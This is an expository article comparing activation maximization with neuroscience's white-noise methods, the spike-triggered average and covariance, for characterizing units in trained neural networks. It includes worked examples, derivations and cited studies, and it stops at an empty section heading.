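# Using neuroscience system identification to characterize features in trained neural networks

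## What it means to describe a unit faithfully

System identification means working out what an unknown system computes by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Sensory neuroscientists began using it in the late 1960s to describe single neurons. More recently, a few researchers have applied the same methods to artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers called weights. Because training sets the weights, nobody knows in advance what a given part of a trained network responds to. A standard way to find out is activation maximization, a search for the one input that activates that part most strongly. Whether the neuroscientists' methods describe the part more faithfully than activation maximization does depends a good deal on what "faithful" means.

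### Units as functions

A unit is one scalar output inside a network, such as a single artificial neuron, one channel of an image network at one position, or a feature that another algorithm has extracted from the network's activity. Each unit is a function that maps an input x of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image, to a response f(x). Wu, David and Gallant (2006), in *Complete Functional Characterization of Sensory Neurons by System Identification*, describe biological neurons in the same terms. Their x is a vector that represents the stimulus, and their y is a scalar response, such as the number of spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. The task is to estimate the function that links x to y by regression on many pairs of the two. In classical neurophysiology, researchers instead built each experiment to test one specific hypothesis about a neuron.

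Nobody can recover an arbitrary function of thousands of variables from samples, so the investigator picks a family of simple functions and fits the best member. The family that matters most here is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model, which Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, used for cells of the retina:

f(x) ≈ N(w·x)

The filter w is a list of weights, one per input component. The product w·x multiplies each component by its weight and adds the results, and N is a fixed function of that sum. In a neuron, N accounts for the threshold below which the cell stays silent and the ceiling on its firing rate. Only the direction of w is meaningful, because doubling w and halving the sensitivity of N leaves every prediction unchanged.

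A small example shows all the parts. Let the input be a patch of nine pixels, measured as deviations from mid-grey, so that −1 is dark and +1 is bright. Let the filter be

```
-1   0  +1
-1   0  +1
-1   0  +1
```

and let N be rectification, which replaces negative sums with zero: f(x) = max(0, w·x). A patch with a dark left column and a bright right column gives 6. The mirror image gives −6, which rectification turns into 0. A uniform patch gives 0 at any brightness, and so does a horizontal edge, because the left and right pixels of each row cancel. The unit is a detector of vertical edges of one polarity. Its input has nine dimensions, but its response depends on only one direction among them.

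That direction spans the unit's relevant subspace, the set of input directions on which the response depends. More complicated units need several filters, w₁ to wₖ, and a function N of the k resulting sums. Ideally, k is far smaller than d. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, describe the main goal of neural characterization as finding a low-dimensional projection of this kind.

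### Receptive fields and stimulus ensembles

The grid of weights above is the unit's receptive field. Here the term has its current neuroscientific meaning, the pattern of input weights that describes what drives the unit. The term originally referred to an area. According to *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology* (Ringach and Shapley, 2004), H. K. Hartline used it in 1940 for the region of a frog's retina where a spot of light could make a given cell fire. In 1953, Stephen Kuffler broadened it to cover any increase or decrease in firing, because the cells he studied in cats were active even without stimulation. Machine-learning engineers still mostly use the term for an area, the patch of the image connected to a unit.

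Hartline already knew that the area he mapped depended on the spot of light he used. In Ringach and Shapley's example, a spot 100 times brighter may produce a receptive field map ten times bigger for the same cell. A map of a nonlinear system always depends partly on the test inputs. The probability distribution they are drawn from is called the stimulus ensemble.

White noise is the simplest ensemble. Each input component varies independently with equal variance, and the distribution is Gaussian unless stated otherwise. On a screen it looks like the "snow" of an untuned television. Gaussian white noise is symmetric in all directions, so any two inputs of equal length are equally likely. Chichilnisky used this symmetry to prove, without knowing N, that an LN neuron's average stimulus before a spike, the spike-triggered average (STA), is proportional to w.

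Wu and colleagues note that white noise is convenient to compute with, but the space of possible noise images is enormous, and random samples almost never contain the structured patterns to which neurons deep in the brain respond. Random sequences of bars, gratings or tones drive many neurons better but explore only part of the input space. Natural images and sounds are effective and cover the appropriate part of the space, but their components are strongly correlated, and an analysis that ignores the correlations gives biased filters.

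### From the ear to artificial networks

The method began in hearing research. *Triggered Correlation* (de Boer and Kuyper, 1968) examines how far an average-response computer, which averages a signal around synchronization pulses, could be used to compute a cross-correlation. If a neuron's spikes supply the pulses, the machine averages the sound that preceded each spike. This is reverse correlation, which starts from the response and works back to the stimulus. It saves a great deal of arithmetic because moments without a spike add nothing to the sum.

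Vision researchers then took up the approach. Marmarelis (1972), in a dissertation on the catfish retina, found Norbert Wiener's original white-noise theory of nonlinear systems impractical for a physical system and replaced its procedure with one based on cross-correlation. The new procedure required, among other things, that the system stay the same during the experiment and that a small number of terms suffice to describe it. He and Ken Naka published a white-noise analysis of a chain of retinal neurons in *Science* the same year. In 1975 Erich Sutter applied the approach to the visual cortex of the cat, using two tape recorders and a camera. One tape held the stimulus and the other held the neuron's responses. On playback, each spike triggered an exposure, so the images added up on the film. Ringach and Shapley know of no earlier calculation of this kind for a cortical cell.

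Researchers applied these methods to artificial networks much later. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) presented 500,000 random colour frames of ten by ten pixels to the units of a model of visual cortex, then used the same covariance analysis that physiologists apply to real cortical cells. In 2019, Borji and Lin ran noise through image classifiers. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed using artificial networks to test neuroscience's tools. She argued that these tools shape the whole field, yet there is little empirical evidence that they find what they are meant to find. For anyone studying networks, her argument implies that a tool's long record of use on brains does not show that it works.

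### Three senses of "faithful"

A description can be faithful in the sense that it recovers the relevant subspace. For the edge unit, an estimated filter meets this standard if it points along w, and its angle from w measures the error. The standard doesn't constrain N, so a description can meet it and still predict responses badly.

Physiologists have more often asked for prediction. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a model on roughly 90% of the data and judging it on the rest, and they insist that statistical significance is not enough: a good estimate predicts responses to stimuli that played no part in the fit. The usual score is variance explained. If g is the description and f the unit, it equals

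1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var f(x)

where the average E and the variance both run over a stated ensemble. Chichilnisky ran a test of this kind on a monkey retinal cell, using root-mean-square error as the score. On a fresh noise sequence the LN model missed the spike counts of one trial by 0.384 spikes per time bin. The average of nine earlier repeats of the same sequence missed by 0.382, so the model was about as good as repeating the experiment nine times. On a second cell it fell somewhat short, with an error of 0.499 against 0.465 for many repeats. Both tests used new noise, though, and noise of the same kind as before. Chichilnisky left open how well the model would do on very different stimuli.

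A description can predict a unit's responses well and still have the wrong subspace, as the edge unit shows. Suppose the ensemble contains only patches whose three rows are identical. A filter with −3, 0, +3 in the middle row and zeros elsewhere then predicts every response perfectly, so no amount of data from that ensemble would reveal that it is the wrong filter. When only the top right pixel is lit, the unit's response is 1, but the filter predicts 0.

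In the remaining sense, a description is faithful if someone can use it to predict what the unit will do, or to change the network's behaviour. Without this requirement, a copy of an artificial network would count as a faithful description of its units, because it predicts them without error, even though it explains nothing. The description should also be brief and capture causal relations. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, links causal explanation to prediction because causal relations still support predictions after an intervention has removed accidental correlations. The essay also warns of "interpretability illusions", where a low-dimensional summary fits a model's behaviour on its training data but fails on a new distribution.

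An account of a unit's inputs gives only limited control over the network's behaviour. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, distinguish the receptive field, which is how the input drives the unit, from the projective field, which is how the unit drives the output. Altering the network's behaviour through a unit requires knowing both. System identification, as physiologists practise it, supplies the receptive field.

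Faithfulness in all three senses depends on the stimulus ensemble. This is clearest for prediction, where the score is computed on a particular ensemble. An estimated subspace cannot reveal a direction along which the test inputs never vary, and a direction that has no influence on a unit's response to photographs may have a large influence on its response to noise. A person's rule of thumb for a unit likewise holds over some range of inputs and fails outside it. The claim that a filter describes a unit is therefore incomplete without the range of inputs it covers.

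### How a network unit differs from a neuron

A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, because spiking is partly random and because the level of anaesthesia or attention changes. In most experiments, physiologists can record from a single cell for several hours at best. Chichilnisky needed repeated trials because noise causes some error in even a perfect model's predictions. An ordinary image classifier in use doesn't have this noise, so the same input always produces the same value. Any prediction error therefore comes from the description or from too few samples. If a description explains 60% of the variance, it is missing the other 40%, which can't be due to noise.

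Trials also take very little compute. Borji and Lin ran a million small noise images through a large pretrained classifier in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) adds that researchers can return to the same unit years later, or in another laboratory, and that image networks reuse their weights across positions. The essay puts the number of distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early vision at about 1,000, against some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Even a million images can be too few, however, because they are sparse in the space of 224 by 224 colour images, which has 150,528 dimensions.

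A unit's response is graded, unlike a spike, and can be negative before rectification. The standard spike-triggered average (STA) divides by the total number of spikes. The corresponding total for a signed unit may be zero, so the analyst has to drop that division and use the covariance between input and response.

The largest difference is that the weights can be inspected. At any x, anyone with the network can compute the exact gradient, the rate at which f(x) changes with each input component. For the edge unit, the gradient equals w where the response is positive and zero where the unit is silent, so one input that activates the unit is enough to recover the whole filter. In his essay, Olah urges researchers to exploit such advantages "as ruthlessly as possible". According to The Transmitter, however, fully understanding a circuit takes, in the worst case, a number of interventions that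 grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even with this access.

Every method gives the same answer for the edge unit, because the strongest input of a fixed length, the noise average and the gradient all point along w. The methods can disagree on units that no single filter describes, and there are four positions on which to use. Supporters of activation maximization look for the strongest input, arguing that everything in the resulting image is there because it raised the response. Those who prefer white noise reply that an extreme input shows one point of the function, while random inputs measure how the unit behaves across all directions. Advocates of natural inputs object that a network never receives noise in use, and that a description should hold for the inputs it does receive. The last group would compute the answer from weights and gradients, since the function is already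 known exactly and sampling can only approximate it.

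## The case for finding the input that drives a unit most

Physiologists searched by hand for stimuli that made neurons fire strongly long before anyone could compute them. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces activation maximization back to this experiment. Hubel and Wiesel could only try the images they had, but anyone with a network's weights can compute how to change an image so that a unit responds more.

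### The objective and the search

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. They looked for the input of a fixed length ρ that maximizes a unit's activation a(x):

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Unless the input's length is fixed, there may be no input that drives a unit most. Doubling the contrast of a patch doubles the edge unit's response, so no patch gives the largest response. With the length fixed, the best patch points along the filter, as it does for any linear unit. Activation maximization therefore extends the familiar pictures of first-layer filters to deeper units, which have no single filter to display. The original claim was only that the maximizing pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing".

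Most later work replaces the fixed length with a penalty R(x), which is large for unnatural inputs:

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)]

Gradient ascent climbs this objective in small steps:

x ← x + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x

The step sizes ε₁ and ε₂ set how strongly each update favours a higher response and a more natural image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran the following loop on GoogLeNet, the image classifier also known as InceptionV1:

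1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels, all at random.
3. Run the network on the result and record the unit's activation.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how the activation changes with each part of the image.
5. Change the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
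6. Go back to step 2, for 2,560 rounds in all.

This version has no explicit penalty, because the random transformations in step 2 do its work.

If a unit is silent on the starting image, its gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximizing the sum that enters the unit's nonlinearity. For the edge unit, the gradient of that sum is w everywhere.

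They tested the method on two kinds of network, using handwritten digits and 12 by 12 patches of natural images. From nine random starting points, most searches for a given unit ended at roughly the same pattern. That surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function that could have many peaks. They also fed each pattern to the other units and found that it mostly drove the unit they had made it for. But with 20 by 20 patches, the search no longer converged on a single maximum. They suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images because those images were simple.

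### Why the search needs a prior

On large photographs, a search without any penalty usually produces high-frequency noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, another image classifier. The network labels the image a bell pepper, but no person would recognize one. Olah and colleagues relate such images to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. They attribute the noise partly to layers that skip or pool pixels, which put checkerboard patterns into the gradient. These images do show something true about the function, but supporters of activation maximization add priors because they want to know how the unit behaves on the sort of input it receives in use.

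The simplest priors suppress fine detail, either by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. Both remove noise, but they also discourage real edges, which is a problem if the unit detects edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularizers because earlier versions of the method had produced less recognizable images. Random shifts and rotations instead favour patterns that still excite the unit after a small displacement, which pixel-level noise rarely does.

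Olah and colleagues also changed the coordinates of the search by describing the image in terms of its spatial frequencies, scaled so that all have equal energy, and removing the correlations between colours. A change of coordinates alters the path of the search without moving the peaks, but it might change which peak the search reaches. They could not tell whether it did or only made the search faster.

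All these priors govern local detail, so the bell pepper unit still produces fragments of pepper scattered across the image. A generator fixes this. It is a second network, G, which its designers train to turn a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The search then runs over codes instead of pixels:

h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

The synthesized images look almost like photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, the 2016 paper that introduced the technique, reports that the same generator also works well for new datasets and somewhat well for other architectures.

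A feature in the picture may come from the generator, however, and not from the unit. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by training a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels. The generator's images for that classifier also had swapped colours, so the generator had not imposed normal ones. This test doesn't settle whether the generator adds shapes or objects.

They also interpret the penalty R(x) as −log p(x), which is larger for images that are less probable under a prior distribution p. With no penalty, all images are equally likely. A penalty on squared length corresponds to a Gaussian distribution with independent pixels, which is white noise. Activation maximization therefore also has a stimulus ensemble, which the investigator sets through the choice of prior.

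### More than one image per unit

A common complaint is that a single image cannot describe a unit that responds to many things. Supporters accept this and make several. They optimize a batch of images together and subtract a term for their similarity:

maximize Σᵢ a(xᵢ) − λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Olah and colleagues measured similarity by comparing which channels of the network are active together in each image, a rough summary of texture. In one case, the ordinary search produced eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the top of a dog's head. The diverse batch included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit detected fur instead. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

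The similarity term, which pushes the images to differ, can introduce irrelevant features, including eyes, and nobody knows how different the images should be. Nguyen and colleagues list other ways to get variety, such as starting from the averages of different groups of training images or maximizing two units at once.

Reversing the sign of the objective gives the input that suppresses a unit most. For the edge unit before rectification, this is the mirror image of the filter. After rectification, every patch that doesn't activate the unit gives the same response, zero, so the search can't identify which one suppresses it most. The search can also target an intermediate response. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, fitted a network to 355 neurons in monkey visual cortex. They then altered white-noise images until the model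 predicted a chosen firing rate, from the 20th to the 80th percentile of the neuron's range.

Investigators usually pair synthetic images with dataset examples. They run the network on a large collection of photographs and display those with the strongest responses, often the top nine. These are inputs of the kind the network receives, and sampling weaker responses as well shows how activation falls off. But each photograph contains many features. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, investigators can't tell from that photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. A synthetic image suggests which feature matters, and investigators can then use the photographs to test that suggestion.

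Sometimes both methods show that a unit has no single theme. One GoogLeNet unit, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues take such cases to suggest that individual neurons may not be the right things to study. The search can still be used, because it works equally well on a weighted combination of neurons.

### The advantages over random inputs

Activation maximization works at any depth because it requires only a gradient. It also takes little compute, since a single backward pass gives the slope of the activation along every input dimension at once. The GoogLeNet recipe uses 2,560 such passes, whereas Borji and Lin used a million noise images.

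Supporters of this method also stress that it finds features random inputs would never trigger. For example, a unit might apply a linear filter to a whole 224 by 224 colour image and stay silent when the filter's output is below half its maximum. Across noise images with the same norm as the best image, the standard deviation of the output is about 1/388 of the maximum, since 388 is roughly the square root of the image's 150,528 dimensions. The threshold is then 194 standard deviations above the mean, so an experimenter could present noise indefinitely and record only zeros.

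Photographs tend to activate units more strongly than noise does, but a set of photographs can also lack a unit's strongest inputs. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) synthesized images for 100 random units in each of four CaffeNet layers. Most of these images activated their unit more strongly than any of over 1.4 million photographs did. For the "honeycomb" output, the synthetic image produced about 1.4 times the response of the best photograph.

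The last advantage is that investigators can test causation by feeding a synthetic image back into the network and measuring the response. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird, confirming the false association that the synthetic images had exposed. This is good evidence about one association, but it doesn't show that people can generally predict a unit's behaviour from such images. Researchers have since examined that broader claim through Geirhos and colleagues' reliability tests and theorems, and through experiments with human observers.

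### Most exciting inputs for real neurons

Researchers can't compute a gradient through a living neuron, so Ponce and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the neuron's responses. They worked in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing. They argue that averaging noise stimuli has not been useful there because it cannot capture nonlinearities. Each experiment began with 40 random textures. After every round, they kept the ten best image codes and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the old ones, and a generator turned the codes into pictures. A session lasted one to three hours, with up to 250 rounds or 10,000 presentations.

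In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly, almost always upwards. Responses to the best synthetic image and the best natural one differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image drew the stronger response in all but one of those. In a smaller test, photographs that resembled a neuron's evolved image drove the neuron more than dissimilar ones did, so the evolved image had some value for predicting responses to other images. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later evaluated the procedure on network units in *XDream*, because the same tests would have taken too long on real neurons.

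The other solution is to build a model that has a gradient. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes this design, which neuroscientists call an inception loop. They record neurons' responses to natural images, train a network to predict them, use the network to synthesize stimuli, and show these to the same neurons. An inception loop in 2019 used five mice and 5,000 natural images per session. The synthesized images became known as most exciting inputs (MEIs), and many contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of the smooth stripes that textbooks describe for this area.

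The most important comparison here is between the most exciting input (MEI) and a linear filter. The experimenters also fitted a linear-nonlinear (LN) model to each neuron and displayed its filter as an image. Of 750 neurons, 569 responded more to the MEI than to the filter. The difference was significant for 228 of them, while ten neurons responded significantly more to the filter. For one mouse, only 1.6% of natural images drove the model to more than half its response to the MEI. But the fitted filter was better than the MEI at predicting responses to new photographs when each was used as a linear filter, so an MEI should not be interpreted as a receptive field.

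Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses inception loops to find which changes in a stimulus a neuron tolerates, and reports that neurons in the mouse's visual cortex are more tolerant than the neurons that provide their input. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no common meaning, which makes it hard to name what a neuron prefers. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, perhaps because all three contain some smaller feature that people overlook.

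In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such features. They used digital twins, which are networks that predict the responses of individual neurons. The twins covered 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey's cortex, and 205 in V4, an intermediate visual area. Each twin ranked 1.2 million photographs by predicted response. A language model used detailed captions of the top 15 and bottom 15 to summarize what each group had in common, in terms of shapes and textures more than objects. An image generator then made new pictures from the summaries alone, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

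In both V1 and V4, the best new picture drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to photographs. Random photographs reached that level for fewer than 9% of neurons, even when given the same search over position, size and rotation as the new pictures. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested but only 56.6% of those in V1, possibly because words specify exact orientations and spacings poorly. Lad and colleagues also cite Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019) as evidence that seemingly uninterpretable neurons can prove selective when the stimuli are varied enough.

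Their own descriptions have not yet been tested on a real neuron. The twin both selected the photographs and scored the new pictures, so any error it makes about a neuron could go undetected. The test also measures only whether a description can produce an extreme response, not how well it would predict the neuron's response to an ordinary photograph.

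## The case for random stimuli: spike-triggered average and covariance

Dehghani points out in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) that many models can share one maximizing stimulus but respond differently to other stimuli. For example, suppose k is a filter of length 1 and three units compute k·x, max(0, k·x), and max(0, k·x − 3). The third unit responds to only about one white-noise input in 740. But among inputs of any fixed length above 3, the one that activates each unit most points along k, so activation maximization returns the same image for all three.

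One way to characterize a unit is to measure its responses to thousands of random inputs. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall (2003) contrast this with the classic experiment, in which the physiologist varies one or two parameters, such as the angle of a bar. The classic design requires a strong assumption about which features drive the neuron, and relaxing that assumption by adding parameters makes the experiment grow combinatorially. White noise contains a little of every pattern. There are also proofs that, when the stimulus is white noise, simple averages recover the directions on which the response depends, under stated conditions and with enough data.

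Chichilnisky also lists some practical benefits. Rapidly changing noise keeps a cell from adapting to one strong stimulus, and it works well for recording from many cells at once. Only the second benefit matters for an ordinary image classifier, but it matters a lot because one batch of noise serves every unit in the network, whereas activation maximization needs a new search for each unit.

Random stimuli still require some assumptions, though much weaker ones than a guess at the preferred stimulus. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues stress in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* that the experimenter still chooses the space from which the noise is drawn. A model fitted to responses to grey noise cannot predict a response to colour, and one fitted with coarse noise cannot predict a response to fine detail. The analysis also assumes an LN model with few filters.

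### The spike-triggered average

Suppose an experimenter presents T inputs and n of them produce a spike. The spike-triggered average (STA) is

STA = (1/n) Σ xᵢ − x̄

where the sum runs over the inputs that produced spikes and x̄ is the mean of all T inputs. If an input produces two spikes, it enters the sum twice. A graded response f(xᵢ) simply replaces the spike count as the weight:

STA = Σ f(xᵢ) xᵢ / Σ f(xᵢ) − x̄

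Chichilnisky's derivation assumes a nonzero average response, which signed activations may not have. Dividing by a total near zero can make the estimate enormous or turn it back to front, so for signed activations the safe choice is the plain cross-correlation,

c = (1/T) Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)(xᵢ − x̄)

where f̄ is the mean response. When f̄ is positive, c equals f̄ times the STA, so the two point the same way and nothing is lost by using c throughout.

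For a unit with one filter, f(x) = N(w·x), the STA under Gaussian white noise is parallel to w. To prove this, let the noise have mean zero and variance 1, and let k be w rescaled to length 1. Split each input into a part along the filter and a part across it:

x = z k + x⊥, with z = k·x

The response depends only on z, because w·x = ‖w‖z. The average of response times input is therefore

E[f(x) x] = E[N(‖w‖z) z] k + E[N(‖w‖z) x⊥]

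Each input z k + x⊥ has a mirror image z k − x⊥. The two have the same z, so the unit responds equally to both. They also have the same length, so the ensemble contains them equally often. Their components perpendicular to k therefore cancel, which makes the second term zero and leaves only a multiple of k.

The argument uses the symmetry of the ensemble only once, to claim that mirror-image stimuli are equally likely. Since k is unknown beforehand, this claim has to hold for mirror images about every possible axis, which radial symmetry guarantees. The shape of N hardly matters. Paninski (2003), in *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques*, points out that N need not be smooth or even continuous. He also proves a converse, that for any ensemble without radial symmetry, some N makes the STA fail to recover the filter, however much data the experimenter collects.

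Under the proof's assumptions, the STA fails only if the number in front of k is zero. For Gaussian noise and a reasonably smooth N, this number equals ‖w‖ times the average slope of N. If N rises somewhere and never falls, as with rectification or a saturating curve, the number is positive and the STA works. If N is even, meaning that it gives the same value for z and −z, the contributions from z and −z cancel and the number is zero. Paninski's version of the condition is that the inputs that trigger spikes must have a nonzero average projection on the filter.

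When a unit has several filters, the mirror argument still works if the reflection is taken across the whole relevant subspace, so the STA still lies within that subspace. But the STA is only one vector, and it blends the filters. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with four filters of different orientations, whose outputs the neuron rectified, squared and added. The STA was the average of the four filters and looked like a round spot with a surround. A physiologist who took it for the cell's receptive field would have wrongly concluded that the cell had no oriented filters.

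### The spike-triggered covariance

The standard example of an even response is the energy unit,

f(x) = (k·x)²

with k again of length 1. Physiologists use the sum of two such terms as a model of complex cells, neurons in visual cortex that respond to an edge regardless of which side is bright. Every input x has an opposite, −x, that drives the unit equally, so the STA is zero. The unit is still highly selective, since it ignores every direction except k.

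What changes is the spread. The inputs that drive the energy unit lie far out along k, on both sides. The spike-triggered covariance (STC) measures this change:

STC = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − a)(xᵢ − a)ᵀ − C

Here the sum again runs over the inputs that produced spikes, a is their mean, and C is the covariance of all the inputs. For graded, non-negative responses, the weight f(xᵢ) / Σ f(xᵢ) replaces 1/(n − 1) in each term. For signed responses, the counterpart of c is the average of (f(xᵢ) − f̄)(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ, which avoids dividing by Σ f(xᵢ).

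The result is a d by d matrix whose eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space. Each eigenvalue gives the change in variance along its eigenvector. When the noise has variance 1, the response-weighted variance itself is easier to quote, and a value of 1 means no change.

The energy unit's mean response is E[z²] = 1. Along k, the weighted variance is E[z² · z²] / E[z²] = 3, because the fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3. Along any perpendicular direction with component y, it is E[z² · y²] / E[z²] = 1, because y and z are independent. The weighted covariance therefore has one eigenvalue of 3, with eigenvector k, and the rest are 1.

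The same independence gives the general guarantee. Under Gaussian noise, weighting inputs by anything that depends only on the relevant directions leaves the distribution along all others untouched, so their variance stays at 1. Any eigenvector with another value belongs to the relevant subspace. The reverse doesn't follow, as these four units with a single filter show:

| Response f(x) | STA along k | Weighted variance along k, after subtracting the STA |
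|---|---|---|
| max(0, k·x) | 1.25 | 0.43 |
| exp(k·x) | 1 | 1 |
| (k·x)² | 0 | 3 |
| exp(−(k·x)²/2) | 0 | 0.5 |

The exponential unit shifts the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, so the STC cannot reveal its filter. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, use this case to argue for including the STA among the recovered directions. Together, the STA and STC recover most filters, though a nonlinearity can in principle leave both the mean and the variance unchanged. For a Gaussian stimulus, the number of nonzero eigenvalues is therefore at most the number of filters, although *What causes a neuron to spike?* states that the two numbers are equal.

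Random stimuli have a clear advantage for the last unit in the table. It responds most when the input has no component along k, so for a given input length, any pattern perpendicular to k drives it maximally. Activation maximization would return an arbitrary one of these many patterns. Minimizing the response would find k, but only if the investigator thought to try it. The STC shows k as a direction with a variance of 0.5, without the investigator having to look for it.

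Radially symmetric stimuli are enough for the STA but not for the covariance analysis. In a symmetric ensemble that is not Gaussian, the components of an input constrain one another. If all inputs have the same length, for instance, a large component along k limits the others, so the variance falls in directions the unit ignores. Paninski reports examples, constructed with Odelia Schwartz, in which the STC estimate converges to a direction perpendicular to the true filter. Samengo and Gollisch found a partial remedy. They proved that under any radially symmetric ensemble the irrelevant directions still share one variance (about 0.8 in one of their simulations), so an analyst can look for departures from that baseline instead of from 1.

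Their proof also settles a minor dispute over how to compute the covariance. Some physiologists subtract the STA first, some remove its direction from the stimuli altogether, and others do neither. The three methods give different eigenvalues but recover the same subspace once the STA is added back.

Dehghani simulated both kinds of unit with 120,000 random samples. For a linear-nonlinear unit, the STA had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter. For an energy unit, that correlation dropped to 0.061, while the leading STC direction reached 0.989. The simulated units satisfied every assumption of the theory, so these results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about trained networks. They do show how a method's failure can, in Dehghani's words, "masquerade as absence of selectivity". Someone who ran only the STA on the energy unit would probably have concluded that it responded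 to nothing in particular.

### Telling a filter from chance

With finite data, the variances along irrelevant directions scatter around 1, and the largest of several hundred can be well above 1 by chance. To estimate how much variation to expect by chance, Schwartz and colleagues shift the spike train in time by a random amount, so that spikes no longer line up with the stimuli that caused them, then rerun the entire analysis and record the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range that each eigenvalue falls within 95% of the time by chance. Shifting preserves the pattern of spikes over time, which matters for neurons. For a network unit tested on independent inputs, shuffling the responses among the inputs is enough.

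The test proceeds one direction at a time. If any real eigenvalues fall outside the chance band, the analyst accepts the direction of the biggest outlier, removes it from the stimuli and computes a new band for the remaining dimensions. The band has to be recomputed because the extremes that chance produces depend on the number of dimensions. The procedure stops when all the remaining eigenvalues fall inside the band. A single pass with a fixed cutoff would be quicker but could miss weaker filters. In one of Schwartz and colleagues' examples, the eigenvalues sloped down so gradually that the cutoff was hard to see, and the nested test found four significant directions.

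Random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large noisy matrices, gives a rough idea of how much data this takes. With d dimensions and n spikes, a raised variance is detectable only if its true value exceeds about

1 + √(d/n)

A 28 by 28 image has d = 784, so the threshold is 3.8 with 100 spikes and 1.28 with 10,000. The energy unit's variance of 3 would be indistinguishable from noise at 100 spikes and would start to be detectable at about 200. Lowered variances are harder to detect. They must be below roughly 1 − √(d/n), which is 0.72 with 10,000 spikes. With 100 spikes this limit is negative, and because a variance cannot be negative, we cannot detect a suppressive direction from the eigenvalues.

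Detecting a filter is easier than measuring it accurately. Paninski derived the angle between the estimated and the true filter for large n and fixed d. For the STA it is approximately

(σ/m) √((d − 1)/n) radians

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the average projection of the spike-triggering inputs on the filter. If a neuron fires in proportion to max(0, k·x), then m is 1.25σ, and 10,000 spikes at d = 784 leave an error of about 13 degrees. His formula for the STC gives about 14 degrees for an energy neuron with the same number of spikes. So the covariance method need not be much hungrier for data than the average, at least when the change in variance is as large as this one. Both errors grow without limit as the effect of the filter on the mean or the variance shrinks, and halving either takes four times the data.

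These formulas use spike counts, which graded responses don't have. A few very large activations can also dominate the sums for a graded response, so the shuffled band is a better guide for network units. The dependence on d/n still applies. Schwartz and colleagues give a rule of thumb from visual cortex of at least 100 spikes per dimension. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so it would require about 15 million spikes. A graphics processor can run that many trials, but the covariance matrix would have almost 23 billion entries.

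More trials do not help with a unit that noise never activates, such as the earlier one with a threshold at half its filter's maximum output. The theorems still hold for such a unit, but they are no use in characterizing it. This is the strongest argument for activation maximization.

### What the eigenvectors mean

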